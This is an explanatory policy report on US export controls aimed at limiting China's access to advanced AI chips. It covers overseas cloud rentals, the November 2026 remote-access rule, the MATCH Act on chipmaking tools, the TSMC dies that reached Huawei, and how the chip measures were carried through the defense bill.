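Some older rules could still restrict a rental, depending on how the chips are used. A seller needs a license to supply chips to a data center, even in a country where sales normally need none, if it knows the data center will use them to help develop weapons of mass destruction or support Chinese military intelligence. American companies and engineers also may not knowingly provide services that support such work, even if no item crosses a border. BIS warned in May 2025 that both sets of rules could apply to training AI models for Chinese customers.

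These rules depend on what the provider knows, and a military laboratory is unlikely to tell the provider its purpose. They also do not cover ordinary commercial work, such as training a chatbot, and the rule on services largely does not apply to foreign cloud companies with no American staff. BIS added a narrower safeguard in January 2026 by requiring Chinese buyers of licensed H200s to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

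### Reported cases

Journalists have uncovered most of the known rentals, and many appear to have been legal at the time.

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training AI models. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, which would be about 2,400 chips at eight per server. The employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, then through a new Malaysian company with local directors.

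That November the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, in machines owned by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud.

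More recently, the New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The site belongs to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Megaspeed also provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia.

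### How much computing China rents

When BIS announced the November rule, it did not say how much computing Chinese companies were renting abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The three cases with chip numbers add up to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s and assuming the 300 servers held Hopper chips. ByteDance's plan accounts for about nine-tenths of this, so the total is much smaller if Aolani never installed all the chips. But the total also excludes Alibaba, Megaspeed's customers and any unreported rentals.

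The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those were three-year contracts at $2.50 per H100 per hour, they would pay for

$$\frac{\$12.58\text{ billion}}{\$2.50 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times 3 \text{ years}} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The contract length and price are guesses, and some of the lost business may have had nothing to do with Chinese customers, since the rule also requires licenses for chips going to five countries. Still, the result suggests that rented computing was large enough to matter beside the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. (SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That figure concerns chips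 inside the country, so it isn't an estimate of rentals.)

### What the November rule does

According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies. BIS did not declare that renting is itself an export. The rule applies to the data center's customers if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever their own offices are. BIS decides applications case by case.

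A data center might buy chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later rent them to Alibaba. BIS treats that as a change of end use, which can count as an in-country transfer under the 2018 law even though nobody moves the chips. The operator then needs a license, and Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions." This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much weaker for a front company that expects to buy only once.

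"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. An H200 scores 15,832 and a B200 scores 36,000, so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H200s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333 \text{ B200s}$$

INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would exceed this limit about seven times over, and ByteDance's planned cluster would exceed it more than a hundred times over. But a company can still do a lot of computing below the limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. An H200 calculates as fast as an H800 at the short bit lengths used for most of that training, so 757 H200s could do the same work in about five months.

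The limit also covers "linked" data centers, which share work over a network, so an operator can't escape it by spreading one customer's chips over several connected sites. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies." If each customer had its own limit, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H200s in the same building without a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and on how to add up computing power. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

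The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

### The Remote Access Security Act and McCormick's language

The Remote Access Security Act is more direct. It would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 law controls, so BIS could require a license for the rental itself and penalize violations. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024 (Export Compliance Daily's *House Passes Bill to End Export Control 'Loophole' for Chips*, 2024), but it did not become law. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill in April 2025. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*).

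Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says BIS could use the new power only after a determination that "the use of the item could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would cover access by foreign persons through the internet or cloud services. This could include a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The November rule doesn't cover that rental because the chips never left the United States.

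Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act with Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, according to Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. He also backed the remote access language in the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders put in the defense bill. According to Faisal, that language targets Chinese AI firms that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. It would make the Commerce Department require licenses, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

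| | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act | McCormick's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | Allows BIS to control remote access itself | Makes Commerce require licenses for remote access |
| Customers covered | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Foreign persons whose use could pose a serious risk | Chinese AI firms, according to news reports |
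| Location of the chips | Outside the United States | Anywhere, including the United States | Overseas data centers |
| Status on December 8, 2026 | In force | Passed by the House, pending in the Senate | In the House's final defense bill |

Because the November rule is already in force, McCormick's language would mainly stop the administration from dropping license requirements. BIS suspended its affiliates rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal with China, and it could offer to suspend this one too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that on the day BIS announced the remote access rule, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But even with license requirements locked in, the administration could still approve applications, as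 it did with the H200, if it wanted the business to continue.

### How a cloud company would check its customers

The November rule requires "robust due diligence," which includes checking whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. In practice, a cloud company would need to do several things:

- Find the customer's ultimate parent, using company registers and ownership documents.
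- Ask resellers who their own customers are, because the rule also covers indirect access.
- Add up the computing power that Chinese customers use across linked sites and compare it with the 12 million limit.
- Repeat these checks when a customer changes owners, expands or starts using the chips for something else.

The Remote Access Security Act would also require more identity checks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, but BIS would have to write the details. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training runs, but it left office without issuing a final rule.

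In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a lighter approach, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Voluntary reporting could help an honest company that is unsure about a customer, but a company that profits from not questioning its customers would have nothing to report.

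### Identifying customers

Opponents of these measures argue that cloud companies can't reliably tell who their customers are. The Malaysian case supports this argument, since a company with three local directors and an offshore parent looks much like any other small business. In the Speedmatrix case, a data center operator that checked only its direct customer might never have learned of Alibaba's involvement.

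The high threshold makes customers easier to vet. Renting 758 H200s at $2.50 an hour each costs about $17 million a year. Few customers spend that much, so a cloud company can investigate each one, and it should ask why a new firm with no products needs so many chips. It also sees payments, logins and network traffic throughout the rental, whereas a chip seller may have no contact with the buyer after delivery.

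A Chinese company could still divide its business among unrelated cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. This works well for running a finished model, since each chip or small group of chips can serve different users, but badly for training a large one, because the chips must constantly exchange data and connections between separate data centers are slow. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to do more of their training in China and run their models overseas, as one would expect if small rentals remain easy to get.

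The exemption for recommender systems may be harder to police. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and the chips it uses to recommend videos can also train a language model. A cloud company that rents out whole servers usually can't see which program a customer is running.

### Lost business and ordinary users

Cloud companies and their suppliers also warn that tighter rules will send customers to Chinese competitors, and some loss of business is certain. Before the rule took effect, The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) said that Malaysian data center projects dependent on Chinese demand were especially exposed to it. A Malaysian operator that loses ByteDance could fill its building with Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's.

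However, Chinese clouds would need enough good chips to take over the work, and Chinese foundries have had trouble producing them. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) also reports that Chinese technology companies reacted to the rule with alarm, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily switch. The risk will grow as Huawei's output rises. For now, the larger danger to American companies is probably that customers with no connection to China will choose a provider that asks fewer questions.

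The fear that the controls will restrict ordinary users applies more to the Remote Access Security Act than to the November rule. A Chinese student who rents one chip uses about 0.1 percent of the rule's threshold. The Act lets BIS decide which uses are a serious risk, so a future administration could set a much lower threshold or no threshold. Even the current rule can cover unexpected companies. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but its ultimate parent, Geely, is in China, so a data center in Europe would need a license to rent Volvo 1,000 H200s for work on driver assistance.

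### Whether access that can be cut off is safer

Supporters of the controls say it makes no sense to forbid a company to own a chip and then let it use as many as it likes. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The argument is most convincing for training, because the Chinese company keeps the trained model permanently even though it never owned the chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and could be sent to China over an ordinary gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

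The best argument for allowing some rentals is that the United States can end them. Data centers that don't get a license by February 17 are supposed to stop providing large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. A similar deadline couldn't recover chips that are already in China. Rented chips also stay where inspectors may be able to visit them, and companies that can rent chips have less reason to buy smuggled ones.

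But cutting off access stops only future use. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips would lose the service the same day, while one that had finished training a model would still have the model. This is a reason to be stricter about training models than about running them, although the November rule uses the same threshold for both. BIS also depends on foreign operators to cut off access, because it can't shut down a server in Johor itself. It can refuse the operator new chips and pressure its government. BIS has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, and by November 24 Malaysia was preparing to warn its data centers about companies the United States had blacklisted.

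## Chipmaking machines and foreign chip factories

China can also get advanced AI chips without buying finished American ones. Its own factories can make them on imported machines, or a foreign foundry can make them for a customer that hides who the chips are for. The MATCH Act, the main bill on chipmaking machines, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt American restrictions. A softened version is in the House's final defense bill of December 8, 2026. The Commerce Department wrote a rule for foundries in January 2025, and a Democratic senator and a Republican House chairman have since pressed the department to enforce it.

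### How light limits a chip

A lithography machine prints a chip's circuits with light. It shines a beam through a patterned mask and a set of lenses onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The factory then removes or adds material according to the pattern, and repeats the process dozens of times. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. In one exposure, the finest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print is

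$$R = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how wide an angle of light the lens can focus. The factor $k_1$ depends on the factory's technique and can't go below 0.25.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use 193-nanometer light. In an immersion DUV machine, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, which reduces the smallest feature the machine can print in one exposure from 52 nanometers to 36. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light and can in principle print features of about 10 nanometers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China.

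Chinese factories get below a half-pitch of 36 nanometers by multi-patterning, or splitting one layer of the chip into several exposures so that new lines fall between the old ones. Two exposures can reduce the half-pitch to 18 nanometers, and four can reduce it to 9. Each extra exposure takes machine time and may be misaligned, so the factory makes fewer chips and throws more of them away. FDD Action (2026), which supports the MATCH Act, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them this way to produce advanced chips.

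### What China can still buy and have repaired

US rules bar the most advanced tools from China and restrict others depending on which factory will use them. For logic chips, which do calculations, the strict rules start at 14 or 16 nanometer-class processes (Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*). A Chinese company can therefore order a tool for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one, a practice that sponsors of the MATCH Act want to stop (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*).

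The Netherlands blocks exports of ASML's more advanced immersion machines to China but has let older models go to Chinese plants that make less advanced chips. China gets most of its immersion machines from ASML and some from Nikon of Japan, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*.

The United States and its allies differ most over servicing. The three large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are not allowed to service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are, even where their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says servicing in China can bring in up to 25 percent of an allied company's income.

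China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (December 2026) puts the share at about a fifth. Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean China is buying much less, because the AI boom has raised ASML's sales elsewhere. The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

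### Two versions of the MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on April 2, 2026, with sponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced a Senate version on April 8. The House text alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad because it added new bans on top of the demand that allies match existing ones. One expert called it a "runaway train," according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026).

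Baumgartner offered a narrower substitute within two weeks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22 (TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* (2026)), and in June Baumgartner filed another version as an amendment to the defense bill. The table compares the June text with the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026).

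| | Bill of April 2 | Amendment of June 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Tools barred from all of China | All immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools, tools for wiring stacked chips, and anything already under a countrywide license requirement | Immersion DUV machines, tools in two existing control entries, and others that officials identify |
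| Plants under the strictest rules | Advanced plants, and any plant with past or present ties to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or Chinese toolmakers | Advanced plants, plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that US rules already restrict, and Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing at those plants | License required, under a policy of denial | License required, with no policy of denial |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

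Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory factories. The June text covers immersion machines by citing an existing entry in the export regulations and dropping one of its technical limits, apparently the one on how precisely a machine aligns its exposures. Dropping that limit would extend coverage to the older ASML models that China can still buy.

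Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make cryogenic etchers, which carve deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. By mid-April, the bill no longer included a countrywide ban on them. Tom's Hardware considers that ban excessive because the bill already restricts shipments to the Chinese companies that worry Washington most.

The 150-day deadline still appeared in news coverage in late November, including in EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). Negotiators may have chosen either period or another one for the December bill. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the December text is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

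### If the allies do not match

Under Baumgartner's June amendment, the Commerce and State Departments would have 90 days to list the tools China can't make well enough or in large enough numbers, and the plants that should not get them. They would also have to consider certain parts, including the light sources for DUV machines and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. To leave one of these parts off the list, officials would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there.

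Diplomats would start asking the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers for matching controls as soon as the bill became law, and would report to Congress after 120 days. At 240 days, officials would either certify that every supplier country had aligned its rules or name those that had not. If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, the 240-day deadline would fall in late August 2027. Commerce could extend it once, to late October, if an ally was taking verifiable steps.

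Commerce would then have to apply American controls to exports from the countries that had not aligned. It could do so in several ways:

- It could extend the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, to machines that now escape it.
- It could count even one controlled American part as enough to bring a foreign machine under US rules. Normally, such parts have to exceed a set share of the machine's value.
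- It could stop American suppliers from providing parts for machines bound for China. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV machines in San Diego, so this would give Washington a hold over ASML without any claim to control the finished machine.

BIS would send letters to the heads of the foreign toolmakers setting out their new duties and the penalties. A company that defied the rules could face fines, lose access to American technology and have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk. If an ally later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own controls on that country. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules or was granting licenses too freely.

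ChinaTalk describes the Act as nearly permanent because no president could undo it alone. A president could not suspend its controls in a trade deal as easily as the administration suspended the affiliates rule. But both texts expire after five years, and the department would still decide how strictly to enforce them.

### The softened servicing ban

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' plants to calibrate them, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think advanced machines in China would stop working within a year without this support. FDD Action says ending this support could make the machines that make Huawei's chips obsolete "within a few years."

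Both estimates assume that China couldn't replace the engineers, but many of them are Chinese, hired locally by ASML and Tokyo Electron or by subcontractors, and could go to work for the chipmakers. Some specialized repairs still need people from abroad. Parts are probably harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the replacement normally comes from Cymer or Gigaphoton in Japan. The Chinese company RSLaser may be able to supply some, and unauthorized dealers sell copied parts for many tools. Chinese toolmakers are already close to the leading companies in etching and deposition (adding thin layers of material), but they have nothing comparable to ASML's lithography machines.

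Without the policy of denial, officials could require a license for every service visit and then grant most of the licenses. The June text requires only that American and allied applications face the same standard, so officials could equalize the rules by letting American companies regain some of the work rather than by taking it away from ASML. The ban on goods is stricter and, on its face, covers any item sent to a listed plant, including spare parts. An ASML engineer might therefore get a license to calibrate a machine but not to install a new laser. ChinaTalk found the bill vague on whether outside suppliers could keep delivering lasers, and expected the administration to enforce no more than it had to.

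### Dutch, Japanese and industry objections

The Dutch government says it, not Washington, should decide what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma have promised to do everything they can to have the bill scrapped, and Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on December 9 and 10. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, also considers the bill too broad, IO+ reports.

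A similar order failed in 1982, when the Reagan administration told European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan gave up within months. ChinaTalk argues that this order would surprise nobody, because Washington has been negotiating over chip tools since the Biden administration. It adds that the Netherlands and Japan already tolerate American rules against smuggling banned tools through other countries, and that the pipeline affected Europe's energy security, while restrictions on the machines would affect the sales of particular companies. But ASML is the most valuable company in the Netherlands and much of the country's technology industry depends on it, which weakens the last point.

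The bill could affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and Tokyo Electron would lose servicing work that its American rivals have already given up. Pressure from allies and American companies helped narrow the April bill, and dropping the countrywide ban on cryogenic etchers directly benefited Tokyo Electron.

American toolmakers have long complained that foreign rivals face looser rules, and this is the sponsors' main commercial argument for the bill. The Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* says the bill would create a level playing field and give diplomats leverage. But American toolmakers would lose sales wherever the bill adds restrictions. To limit those losses, the June text does not direct officials to impose American controls that allied controls don't match in practice.

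China's embassy says the United States is stretching the idea of national security to coerce other countries. In July it warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that China could retaliate and could develop its own tools faster. Beijing has been trying to replace foreign tools for years, but the Act could speed up that effort, because a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy from Tokyo Electron has to buy from a domestic supplier and help it improve. This risk is greatest for etching and deposition, where Chinese tools are already good, and smallest for lithography.

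### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

Even a complete ban on machines would not stop a Chinese company from using someone else's factory. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced chips in 2020. But in October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found that TSMC had made its main die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. The design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company linked to the bitcoin equipment maker Bitmain. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

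The dies were for the Ascend 910B, whose commonly reported speed is 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 5,120, just above the main threshold of 4,800, so TSMC needed a license to send such chips to China whether the buyer was Huawei or Sophgo. Government sources told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. An H100 does about 989 trillion of the same operations, so the dies were potentially worth

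$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{320}{989} \approx 650{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

This is about equal to Epoch AI's estimate of the total computing power of Nvidia chips smuggled into China through 2025. The real figure is lower because some dies fail during packaging, when a factory joins them to memory and seals them into a finished chip. Even so, China may have gained nearly as much computing power through a single false customer at one foundry as it did through hundreds of smugglers.

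After the dies had shipped, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. News reports in April 2025 said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Because penalties can be up to twice the value of the transactions, a penalty that large would imply at least $500 million of unlawful sales.

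### The rule on checking foundry customers

A foundry often can't easily tell how powerful a finished chip will be, because it ships bare dies and the chip's power depends partly on how many dies another company later packages together. Before 2025, a foundry could largely rely on what its customer said about the product. Under BIS's foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, it must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16 nanometer class or finer process is an advanced AI chip, unless it has specific evidence to the contrary.

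The foundry can show that a chip is harmless if BIS has approved its designer. It can also rely on an attestation that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but only if the foundry packages the chip itself or an approved packaging company makes the attestation. That limit allows most phone chips and is below the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Counting transistors is easier than predicting performance, and the packaging company knows how many dies went into the product.

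The presumption determines only what kind of chip the foundry is exporting. Whether the foundry needs a license still depends on the chip's destination and buyer. This limit hardly mattered in January 2025, because the AI diffusion rule was about to require licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and so removed the license requirement for many destinations. TSMC could then presume that a die was an advanced AI chip and still send it to an unknown designer in Singapore without a license.

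### The demands of Warren and Moolenaar

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on July 23, 2026, using her right under the 2018 Act to demand the agency's records on this gap. She argued that the department had recreated the conditions in which Huawei got its dies and had failed to act even though outside experts had pointed out the problem. According to the Senate Banking Committee minority's announcement, Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement.

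Warren's comparison with the Huawei case goes a little too far. Sophgo was a Chinese company, and advanced chips for Chinese companies have needed a license all along. If BIS enforces the presumption, a foundry could not make that sale again without a license or evidence that the chip was harmless. The gap is front companies outside China with hidden Chinese owners, which a careful smuggler would use next time.

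John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, made a similar complaint in August and called on the government to enforce the rule. His letter said the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity" about whether foundries could send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Moolenaar and Warren claim that the foundry rule lost force when the department stopped enforcing another rule. Their claim is narrower and better supported than the one in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, which describes the announcement as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule itself.

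Commerce's guidance of May 31 left the status of foundry checks unclear. Its interim rule of November 19 goes further. A foundry that has to presume a die is advanced should now need a license to send it to Singapore, Malaysia or the three other countries the rule covers. But the rule also ended the worldwide requirement that Warren wanted enforced, so a front company in South Korea, which the rule does not cover, could still exploit the gap.

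### Memory chips

Huawei could not use its TSMC dies without high bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Each 910B die needs four stacks, so 2 million dies would need 8 million stacks. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's supply, and since December 2024 American rules have stopped them from selling it to China as a separate component. By September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis was calling this memory the bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production.

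CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM, or working memory, is the country's best hope of making its own stacked memory, which is built from DRAM. YMTC makes NAND, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. Both companies rely heavily on ASML's machines, according to CSIS, so the MATCH Act could limit Chinese AI chip production by restricting the memory supply, even where SMIC can make the processors. The April bill also named the tools that make the vertical wires between stacked dies. The June text no longer names them, though the control entries it cites may cover some.

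CSIS warns that a sudden loss of tools or servicing would reduce what CXMT and YMTC can produce and raise memory prices, including for American data centers and electronics makers. Buyers are especially vulnerable to price increases now because memory is already scarce. Congress would struggle to avoid these increases by targeting only memory for AI, because the memory stacks used with AI chips are made from DRAM, and CXMT can use the same immersion machines to make memory for phones and laptops.

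## Passing the chip measures through the annual defense bill

Congress could turn the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into law in December 2026 without a separate floor vote on any of them. All three are in the House's final text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, dated December 8. Lawmakers tried this a year earlier with one measure, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators removed it shortly before the final votes.

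### How a chip bill gets into the defense bill

Congress has enacted a defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), every year since fiscal 1962, according to Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025). A standalone chip bill needs Senate floor time, which most bills never get, and 41 senators can usually block it there. Once the same language is in the NDAA, a senator has to vote against the whole defense bill to oppose it.

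Each chamber's armed services committee writes its own version of the defense bill. The chairman and senior minority member of each committee then usually negotiate a single text in private. If another committee has jurisdiction over a measure, the negotiators ask that committee's leaders whether they object, and they normally leave out anything its chairman opposes. Party leaders also review the text. The House and Senate then vote on the whole package, with almost no chance to amend it.

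A company that wants a measure removed therefore needs to persuade only one or two people in the right positions, not a majority. For chip exports, those people include the chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. Brian Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, so in 2026 it was Tim Scott, the Banking chairman, whose consent was in doubt.

A chairman has more power to block a measure than to get one into the defense bill. In October 2025, the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* listed Chairman Scott's housing bill among his top priorities in the version the Senate had just passed. Negotiators left it out of the final text, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions*. They also left out fertility treatment for service members, which House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed.

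### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

The GAIN AI Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks, would have required American makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American firms before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, proposed adding it to the Senate's defense bill on September 4, 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA*, 2025). The Senate passed the bill, including the chip language, 77 to 20 on October 9 (LaRoss, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*, 2025). The House had passed its own version a month earlier, 231 to 196.

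The Business Times reports that Nvidia then led a lobbying effort to remove the act, with White House support. The company said American customers were not short of chips, so the act would solve a problem that didn't exist. Microsoft, a very large buyer of the chips, supported the act and would have benefited from it.

Negotiators published the final text of the defense bill on December 7 without the GAIN AI Act. The House passed the bill on December 10, and the Senate passed it on December 17 by 77 to 20, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA* (2025). The Senate had passed its earlier version, which included the act, by the same vote, so nobody can tell from the votes how many senators cared about the act.

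The negotiators had no general objection to measures against China. They kept the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese industries. Scott celebrated the act in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025). A likelier reason for the White House's opposition is that President Trump was about to allow H200 sales to China, a decision he announced the day after the bill's text came out. Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 licensing rule, under which Chinese orders may not delay American ones.

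### The three measures in 2026

This time the sponsors started earlier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. By the summer, the committee had also approved versions of the other two bills. Banks introduced a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act on April 30, with three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, and two Republicans as original cosponsors, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

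Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved its defense bill on June 4. Sponsors filed all three chip measures as amendments to the bill that month. In mid-July, senators put the measures in their manager's amendment, a package of changes that the lawmakers managing a bill agree on in advance. To get the measures included, the sponsors agreed to shorten the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

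Scott was the last obstacle. He first signaled support for the measures on December 3, the day of Jensen Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. The Business Times reports that his approval allowed lawmakers to put the measures in the final text.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three chip measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
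| Senate's own bill | In the version passed on October 9 | In the manager's amendment, but Democrats blocked debate on July 14 |
| Senate Banking chairman | Did not list it among his top priorities | Endorsed the measures on December 3 |
| White House | Backed the lobbying against it | Had taken no public position by mid-July |
| Nvidia | Led the lobbying against it | Said on November 30 that it would support limits set by Congress |
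| Final text | Left out | In the House text of December 8 |

The Business Times credits the criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to back the package. The criticism explains the timing of Scott's endorsement better than the measures' progress, because the measures were in the Senate package almost four months before Huang's affair became public. But the GAIN AI Act had got at least as far in 2025 and was dropped only in the final negotiations. During the final negotiations in 2026, Nvidia was answering questions under oath and was in a weak position to ask chairmen for favors.

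### Where the bill stands

As of December 9, 2026, the House had not voted on the final text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that it could vote that week.

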